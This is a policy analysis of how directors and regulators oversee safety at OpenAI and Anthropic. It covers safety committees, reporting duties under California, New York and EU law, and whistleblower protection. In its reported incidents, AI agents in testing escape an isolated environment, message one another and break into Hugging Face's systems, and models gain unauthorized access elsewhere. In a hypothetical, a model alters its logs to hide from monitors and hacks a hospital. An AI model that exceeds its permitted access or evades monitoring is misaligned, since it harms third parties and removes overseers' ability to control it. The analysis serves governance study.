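OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so either state's attorney general could have challenged its restructuring. Both agreed not to object in return for commitments. The commitments to California are in a six-page memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General's Office (2025) and the nonprofit. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists its main terms. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

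The California memorandum has only two parties, the attorney general and the Foundation, so California would probably have to enforce the many promises about the company's conduct through the Foundation. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Directors, employees and members of the public can tell the attorney general that OpenAI has broken the agreement, but the text gives them no right to sue.

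Under one of OpenAI Group's commitments, its charter must make an exception for safety and security issues to the balancing of interests usually required of a public benefit corporation's directors. On those issues, directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. The same rule applies to decisions that members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) make in that role.

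If an executive warned that delaying a risky release would lose a large customer, Anthropic's directors could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI Group's directors would have to ignore it. If they considered it anyway, a dissenting director could ask for the minutes to record that they had done so.

A majority can get around this rule fairly easily, though. It could argue that a quick release serves the mission because people will benefit from the model, or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity, and an aim that broad can justify speed as well as caution. The majority could also deny that the decision concerns safety, since OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security".

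In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that criticized OpenAI's original restructuring plan, identified two further weaknesses. The first is a warrant that will give the Foundation extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This gives the Foundation a financial reason to favor speed, even though its SSC members must disregard it. The second is that stockholders share the Foundation's power to remove company directors. They can do so by a two-thirds vote, although the other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation held 26% of the common equity after the restructuring, so if every share carries an equal vote, removing a director who put safety first would take about nine-tenths of the other shares without the Foundation's support.

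### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began as an advisory body. When OpenAI announced it in May 2024, the committee had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board, and one of its four members was the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024 the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a written consent, which OpenAI has not published.

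The memorandum kept the SSC at the Foundation and confirmed three powers:

- It oversees the safety and security practices that OpenAI follows in developing and deploying models.
- It has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the Foundation and the company.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.

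The third power matters most to a director who thinks the thresholds themselves are too lax, because she can use it without showing that anyone broke a rule. The approval right is harder to assess because OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general but did not have to publish it, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public confirmation that it is in force.

The chair of OpenAI's safety committee must be a director of the OpenAI Foundation who does not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has held the post since before the restructuring. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must also receive all the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety and security.

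This makes escalation much easier for an outvoted company director. Kolter may well have heard the debate himself and should have the same papers, so the director can ask him to act without telling him anything he isn't entitled to know. But this clause entitles him only to information that management gives the company's board, so it doesn't cover a failed test that executives keep from the directors. The SSC would have to learn of the problem some other way, then ask about it under its general oversight power.

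Paul Christiano's position as an observer is less secure, because the memorandum guarantees observation rights only to the chair.

### What the attorneys general have to be told

OpenAI owes the attorneys general several kinds of notice:

| What OpenAI must disclose | To whom | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A change of control of the company, a change to its mission, or a charter amendment that weakens the Foundation's rights over it | California and Delaware | At least 21 days before the Foundation consents |
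| A move of either headquarters out of California | California | At least 21 days before the Foundation consents |
| A material change to the SSC's authority | California | In advance, with no set period |
| The contract giving the SSC its approval right, and any material amendment | California | Promptly |
| Significant changes in corporate governance | Delaware | In advance |

In California, the 21-day notice must include all the material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal and charge the Foundation for their work.

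The memorandum also requires senior people from the company to be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available to meet the office twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission. Oddly, these provisions do not mention the SSC. Some directors may belong to both committees, but the SSC itself has no scheduled meeting with the attorney general.

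None of these clauses requires a director to report a safety concern. The notice duties fall on OpenAI, mostly on the Foundation, and concern its structure. The Foundation would have to notify California before taking away the SSC's power to halt releases, but no notice would be due if the company ignored a halt or kept information from the SSC. A director at one of the meetings could be asked about an unsafe model, and OpenAI's promise to keep the office informed would help her justify a full answer, although the memorandum does not release anyone from confidentiality.

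Apart from these agreements, the attorneys general can also enforce the duties that Foundation directors owe to the nonprofit and its mission. Not For Private Gain interprets this as allowing them to intervene if the SSC approves the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. This power would be strong if they knew what the SSC had decided and why, but the notice duties do not require OpenAI to tell them.

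### The committee's record so far

Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 is the best available evidence of the SSC's work. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions. He also testified that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain's report on the transcript.

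Kolter was under oath, so the committee very probably affects release dates, although his testimony helped OpenAI, a defendant in the case. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback might mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

OpenAI's release of its Astra model in September 2026 would have been a harder test. The company's Preparedness Framework leaves the safeguards for "critical" capabilities to a later update, which OpenAI was supposed to make before any model reached that level. By early September OpenAI had rated Astra critical for cyber operations but still had not updated the framework, according to Not For Private Gain. The SSC has the final say on such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов,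 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. It presumably approved this one, but without the updated framework, outsiders had no published standard for judging that decision.

Not For Private Gain's report criticized the Foundation's oversight on three main grounds:

- **Staffing.** The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had no chief executive either. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".
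- **Overlap.** Kolter was still the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sat on both boards and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers.
- **Secrecy.** OpenAI had not published the document defining the SSC's authority or explained how the committee used it.

The staffing criticism seems the most serious. Without its own staff, a committee has to rely on the company's researchers to report problems and on the company's managers to let them. The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two. The Foundation could therefore probably get more help for the SSC if its directors insisted, but most of them are also directors of the company,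 which would have to pay for it.

OpenAI partly addressed criticism of the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's when the Foundation appointed Christiano on September 9. The appointment came about seven weeks before the one-year deadline for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. The California text is slightly awkward because "at least one current NFP director", read strictly, could mean that someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025 had to leave the company's board. Delaware asked only for two Foundation-only directors, including the SSC's chair. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the agreement's first year, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, though it calls this the bare minimum. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

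When it announced the appointment, the OpenAI Foundation credited the two attorneys general with strengthening its governance and said the SSC's remit covered all of OpenAI. It did not address staffing or say what the committee had done. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other SSC members took the risks, but also that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders still have very little evidence of that kind about the SSC.

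OpenAI also promised to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had not published one by early September, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI could still argue, though not for much longer, that it needed to finish the year before writing it up.

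### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. About 700 agents took part. Not For Private Gain pieced together what OpenAI's staff had known beforehand, mostly from the company's own later disclosures:

- **May 12:** Agents that were supposed to be separate began exchanging messages. A team noticed as early as May but did not grasp what it meant.
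- **June 27:** Staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- **July 4:** Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests three days later.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly, without knowing who was responsible.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announced that its models had done it.

The SSC oversees the development of models as well as their release, so it could have asked for the tests to stop at any point from May onward. But Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, or whether it had any part in the decision to resume testing. OpenAI has said only that the SSC would oversee the investigation afterwards. Сизов reported that, by the time of Christiano's appointment, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents and OpenAI had not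 answered TechCrunch's question about his view of its safety practices.

The SSC's apparent inaction has two likely explanations, with different remedies. Staff may not have recognized that the warning signs were serious enough to report upward. Kolter's right to see the company board's papers would not have helped then, because the papers would not have mentioned the problem, but a rule requiring staff to tell the SSC about every escape from a test environment would have. Alternatively, the committee may have been told of the decision to continue and accepted it, in which case it needed more expertise or more independence. The timing makes the first explanation more likely, since OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack, but it does not show what the SSC knew about the earlier warning signs.

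California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, and sued on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the quarterly meetings and the subpoena may have given the attorney general information the public lacked, though the complaint attributes that information to the investigation.

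The suit names the Foundation and the company as defendants, but no individual directors. It was filed in the court designated in the memorandum for disputes, but press accounts of the complaint describe claims under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and none under the memorandum. Those laws let the state seek orders changing OpenAI's practices and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The memorandum lists no penalties, and proving that directors considered something other than the mission would require showing what they were thinking.

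OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He told CBS News that OpenAI would keep sharing information with Attorney General Bonta (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). But Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

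The lawsuit could eventually show what the SSC knew, because the state can ask the court to order the Foundation to hand over the committee's minutes and emails. Bonta's office has also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, which would include directors. But because the office now opposes the Foundation in court as well as supervising it, OpenAI's lawyers would have a stronger argument that a director who volunteered confidential papers was harming the organization she served.

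### The letter from three dismissed researchers

Staff can tell the SSC about problems that managers have not passed on, which is partly why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers matters to the committee. A week after losing their jobs, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC, the Mission Advisory Council and the Safety Advisory Group, which assesses risks under the Preparedness Framework. The letter is undated, but it refers to commitments that Altman had made the previous month, in September, so it must be from October 2026.

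Against OpenAI's account that they broke its policies on sensitive information, the letter gives a different explanation for each of them:

- Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that examined the Hugging Face incident. He said he had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing as the investigation went on.
- Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and had kept his managers informed.
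- Jasmine Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked for the access to end, that the IT department had failed to remove it, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

They also denied leaking information about a new model design to the press. They had heard rumors about a memo to the board, but said OpenAI had never raised the allegation with them.

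The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone can break a written policy while doing what colleagues have always done, particularly if the policy is changing. Outsiders cannot tell which rules applied or what the researchers shared, and the letter gives only the researchers' side. But their argument about the effect on others does not depend on who is right. If people at OpenAI no longer know which outside contacts are allowed, some will avoid any contact that might get them dismissed, and they may also become more careful about what they tell the board.

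Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The SSC could take up all three requests under its power to oversee safety practices. However, the memorandum does not require the SSC to investigate or reply to staff complaints, and gives it no express power over dismissals.

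### Anthropic's committee and its reporting policy

Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, but its position is weaker than the SSC's, at least on paper. The SSC belongs to a separate nonprofit, which must notify California before reducing the SSC's authority. Anthropic's committee is part of the company's board, which can normally change the committee's members or take back its powers. A director who lost a vote of the full board and then went to the committee would therefore be appealing to a smaller group of the same people. She might still do better there, because a committee has more time to question staff and examine test results.

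Warnings from staff reach the board mainly through the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's rules for testing its models and deciding what safeguards they need. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying it out. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven co-founders, took the job in October 2024. Under the 2025 version of the policy, reports of noncompliance work like this:

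1. An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken the RSP tells the officer, anonymously if they prefer.
2. Anthropic investigates and corrects any breach that it confirms.
3. The officer regularly updates the board on substantial cases and overall trends.
4. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, it can go to one or more directors instead.

The board therefore usually hears about a problem from the executive responsible for preventing it, who also judges whether it is substantial. In 2024 Anthropic had described a further safeguard, in which the officer would send both the board and the Trust a quarterly report listing any deficiencies and would give earlier warning of serious failures. The report gave the trustees a source of information besides the directors they had elected.

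Anthropic's noncompliance reporting policy of December 2025 applies to board members but describes its protections as being for employees. An outside director can apparently use it to report a breach, but she can't be sure that its promise against retaliation would protect her if colleagues removed her from a committee or declined to renominate her. The procedure is also of limited use to her because reports can go no higher than the board, where she already sits.

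The policy also covers noncompliance with the RSP rather than safety in general. According to Not For Private Gain, Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing, in incidents that it considered less serious than OpenAI's. Such an incident might not break any particular commitment in the RSP. Anthropic substantially rewrote the RSP in February 2026, so what counts as noncompliance has changed since it adopted the reporting policy.

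### What the Trust can do with a warning

If a director told the trustees that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, the trustees could not halt the release themselves, but they could raise it with management. They could also ask the directors they elected to demand the test results and propose a delay. This would probably be their most useful step, because those directors could make the board discuss the matter even if they lost the vote.

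The Trust's power to replace directors is a poor tool for stopping a release. The three directors whom the Trust alone elects are the most likely to share its concerns already, and replacing them would not change the votes of the other four. Using the power makes more sense if those three have been ignoring warnings, but their replacements would still need time to learn enough to challenge management.

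The trustees would also struggle to sue the company for neglecting its public purpose. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders suing to enforce a listed PBC's duty to balance profit with other interests must together own 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The Trust's single share would almost certainly fall short, so the trustees would need other stockholders to join them. Now that Anthropic is listed, a fairly small investment fund could meet the requirement more easily than the Trust.

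## Legal duties to act on safety warnings and report incidents to government

Delaware law expects directors to set up some way of hearing about their company's main dangers, and stockholders can sue directors who do not try. This duty binds each director but seldom requires her to tell a regulator anything. Some governments also require AI developers to report certain incidents to regulators, and that obligation falls on the company rather than its directors.

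### What Delaware expects a board to find out

The duty of oversight takes its modern form from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company, so lawyers call a suit over it a Caremark claim. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*, stockholders usually allege one of two failures:

1. The directors never tried to set up a reasonable system for reporting risks to the board.
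2. They had a system but failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring serious warnings, or "red flags".

For either claim, the directors must have acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. Bad faith makes the failure a breach of the duty of loyalty.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned the first failure. Blue Bell made only ice cream, and in 2015 contamination led to widespread recalls and was linked to three deaths, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (2019). Managers had seen test reports of the bacterium listeria in some plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them, according to Skadden (2019). The stockholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for discussing food safety and no rule on when managers had to report problems. In *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the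 Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed. The defendants had pointed out that government inspectors regularly visited the plants, but the court replied that obeying regulations does not show that the board itself was monitoring safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

Boeing's stockholders alleged both failures after two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, refused to dismiss most of their suit. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that the judge found they had plausibly alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the two crashes. The case settled for $237.5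 million, JD Supra reported. Like the Puda Coal ruling, the Blue Bell and Boeing rulings came early in the litigation, so neither found a director liable.

A board that has a reporting system is much harder to sue successfully. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another Boeing aircraft in flight, and stockholders sued again. By then the board had a safety committee and received frequent reports, some warning of inexperienced workers and weak quality control. Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026. She held that the directors had used their business judgment about how to respond, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*.

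The system cannot leave managers free to decide what the board hears. For example, the directors of Teligent, a drug company, allegedly had no committee for regulatory compliance and no formal rules for reporting compliance issues to the board. A Delaware judge let the claim against them proceed in September 2025, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*. The judge also let claims proceed against the chief executive and chief scientific officer, who had allegedly kept regulatory problems from the board.

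OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees and written reporting procedures, so the first kind of claim would probably fail against their directors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has some say over which breaches reach the board, which slightly resembles Teligent, but he has to update the board regularly. The second kind of claim is a more realistic threat. Stockholders would have to show that directors knew of a grave danger and consciously did nothing, and a dissenting director's objections in the minutes could be their best evidence.

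### Why the duty rarely leads to a regulator

Directors owe the duty of oversight to the corporation. Stockholders who sue over a breach do so on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company, so relatives of people killed in the Boeing crashes could not use the duty to recover their own losses. For the same reason, a director can normally meet the duty by acting inside the company, for example by ordering more tests or delaying a release, without also telling the government.

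The position changes when a statute requires a report. Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly cause the company to break the law, even if breaking it would be profitable. A majority that voted to conceal an incident it knew the company had to report would therefore breach that duty.

A board majority that honestly doubted whether the law applied would be much safer from liability. Illumina, the gene-sequencing company, completed an acquisition despite a European order to wait. Its directors had taken extensive legal advice and believed that the European Commission lacked jurisdiction, and Europe's highest court later agreed. In October 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed the stockholders' suit, describing the decision as business judgment under uncertain regulatory risk, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger*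 (2026). An AI developer's board would have a similar defense if it had a plausible legal opinion that an incident was not reportable, so vague reporting laws protect directors who prefer not to report.

No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Stockholders have since sued directors over AI, but mostly about copyright and money. The suit against Alphabet's board concerns training on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026). A suit against Apple's directors also concerns copyright, and one against Oracle's directors concerns spending on data centers.

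The closest thing to a safety case came in November 2026, when nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block their development of AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* lists only companies as defendants. The nonprofits also sued as outsiders, not on any company's behalf, so this is not a Caremark claim.

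### California's reporting law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or started to. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, are "large" and have extra duties. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), any of these is a critical safety incident:

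- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

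A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

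The definition excludes many serious incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, the incident would have qualified only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the required way, assuming nobody was physically harmed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring for such intrusions during training and testing. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to more incidents in which developers lose control of their models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that the recommendations that followed in November would widen reporting and let the state order an emergency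 shutdown. The existing definition applies until lawmakers act on those recommendations.

If a board votes 4–3 to release a model that failed a test because it could help someone make a virus, no reportable incident has happened yet. But SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases a model, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A director who lost the vote can compare the published summary with the test results she saw, and object if management has left out the bad ones.

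SB 53 also requires a large developer to let employees who work on critical safety risks report dangers or violations anonymously inside the company. At least once a quarter, the developer must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. At Anthropic, this gives outside directors a source of information that does not depend on the Responsible Scaling Officer's view of what is substantial.

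At OpenAI, the quarterly rule presumably covers the company's directors, not the Foundation's. Zico Kolter should still get the reports, since he is entitled to the company board's regular papers, but Paul Christiano has no such guarantee. The $1 million penalty does not cover the quarterly rule, which is in a different part of California law. A director who stops receiving the reports would have to press for them herself.

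### New York's law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The main remaining difference is that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write detailed rules and enforce them.

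New York's 72-hour deadline may be less strict than it looks. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a description in which the 72 hours begin once the company has determined that a critical safety incident occurred. If the final rules work that way, a company can put off the deadline by continuing to investigate. The department could prevent this by setting a time limit for the investigation.

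New York's attorney general can sue over violations of the RAISE Act, but private individuals cannot, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* noted that the final act dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

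### The EU's rules and the role they give the board

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

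The Act sets no number of days for these reports. The deadlines are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign. They run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What happened | Time for a first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or stolen weights | 5 days |
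| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model was involved, even before it has proof.

The code gives the board more to do than either state's law does. Signatories must make someone responsible for overseeing how the company manages severe risks, and can assign this to a board committee or another suitable independent body. Anthropic's safety and risk committee and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could each fill this role. A committee in this role does not have to approve each incident report, and the code does not make individual directors liable for late reports.

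A director does not have to sign an incident report. SB 53 requires four things in a report: the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four. The EU code calls for more detail about causes and remedies, but not a director's signature. In practice, management will usually decide whether to file, and the board may learn of the decision only later.

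### One incident under all three laws

A hypothetical developer has more than $500 million in revenue, has signed the EU code, and sells its model in New York and Europe. This example assumes that New York defines an incident as California does, and that New York's reporting period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred.

- **Monday, March 1, 2027:** An engineer finds gaps in the activity logs of a model doing routine coding work.
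- **Wednesday, March 3:** Staff confirm that the model altered the logs to hide from its monitors. It had also broken into the computers of a hospital in Belgium.
- **Friday, March 5:** The company's chief lawyer concludes that no report is due in California or New York, because nobody has come to harm and the catastrophic risk has not materially increased.
- **Monday, March 8:** The hospital tells the company that the break-in delayed a patient's treatment and seriously injured her.

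A director thinks the model's deception was reportable as soon as staff confirmed it. The deadlines depend partly on whether she or the lawyer is right:

| | If the deception was reportable on March 3 | If only the injury made it reportable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | March 18 | March 23 |
| New York | March 6, if the company made its determination on March 3 | March 11, if it makes its determination on March 8 |
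| EU code | March 8, because of the cyberattack | March 8 for the cyberattack, and March 23 for the injury |

If other patients are still in danger on March 8, California's 24-hour rule also applies. If the European report is filed on March 8, the first update would be due four weeks later, by April 5.

The lawyer's opinion affects the European deadline least, because a serious cyberattack triggers that deadline even if nobody is hurt. Once the company has reported a cyberattack to the AI Office, the director can ask why it has not told California.

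On March 5 she should ask for the logs and the lawyer's written reasoning, which a Delaware company can rarely keep from a director. She should then put her own reasons in writing. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warned companies' lawyers that SB 53 does not define "discover". The company might therefore argue later that it discovered the incident only on March 8, and a detailed note from a director on March 5 would make that harder to believe. For New York, she should also ask the board to set a date for deciding whether the incident qualifies, because the reporting period might otherwise never start.

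She can also ask the board to report the incident even if it is unclear whether it qualifies. Reporting carries little legal risk, since the states do not penalize an honest report of something that turns out not to qualify. A majority may still refuse, perhaps because the report could prompt an investigation.

A director of OpenAI or Anthropic who loses that vote can go to the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Trust, respectively. California and New York also accept incident reports from members of the public, which seems to include her. California's emergency office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. SB 53 does not release a director from confidentiality when she files such a report, and its protections against retaliation are for employees. In Europe she could contact the AI Office, but the code gives her no special right to file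 on the company's behalf.

### Whether Washington has displaced the state laws

Federal action had not displaced either state law by early December 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. The White House's policy framework of March 2026 imposes no obligations and overrides no state law, as National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* explains. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which some state laws would conflict with federal rules. The statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

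Congress could change this by passing the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that states keep any rules stricter than the federal ones. Her proposal has better prospects because Democrats won both houses of Congress in that month's elections. They take control in January 2027, days after New York's law takes effect.

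Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then comply with that standard instead. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then violates it also violates SB 53.

### Putting outside testers in the company

All three reporting regimes depend on the company to recognize an incident and report it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed relying less on the company's word in an essay published on November 30, 2026. His outline for federal legislation has five parts, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026):

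- Developers would assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successors.
- The government could block training or use of a model if its capabilities passed set limits without matching progress on safety.

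Under this system, an evaluator could have seen the altered logs on March 1 and told the government without waiting for the chief lawyer's opinion, so a director would not have had to risk a lawsuit to get the information out. The evaluator would probably also have understood the logs better than most directors.

Amodei's proposal depends on how much evaluators can see and what happens when they object. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits but suspects that a determined company could game any risk report the law specified. He also thinks developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in a plan to require the federal Center for AI Standards and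 Innovation to test models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Amodei's proposal is stronger on this point because the government could stop a model.

Others think the plan does not go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Anthropic has already adopted parts of the plan, but its trial waiting period is 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

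Directors would still decide how to respond to a bad finding that fell short of the government's limits, and whether to give evaluators the access they ask for. They could not leave safety to the evaluators, because the Blue Bell directors made a similar argument about government inspectors and it failed. A board would need to hear from the evaluators directly, since a summary from management could leave out findings that management disliked. Directors who had read a serious warning from an evaluator would also find it much harder to tell a court that they had not known.

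## Whether whistleblower law protects directors

An outside director who reports a safety concern to an authority can lose her seat or committee posts, and the company can sue her for breaching confidentiality. Most whistleblower laws deal with retaliation, but American ones generally protect only employees, and outside directors are not employees. A few narrower American rules stop a company from suing or silencing any individual who reports. The European Union's directive explicitly protects non-executive directors, while it is unsettled whether British law does.

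### Why the newer laws concentrate on employees

When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, putting at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the law had offered him little protection.

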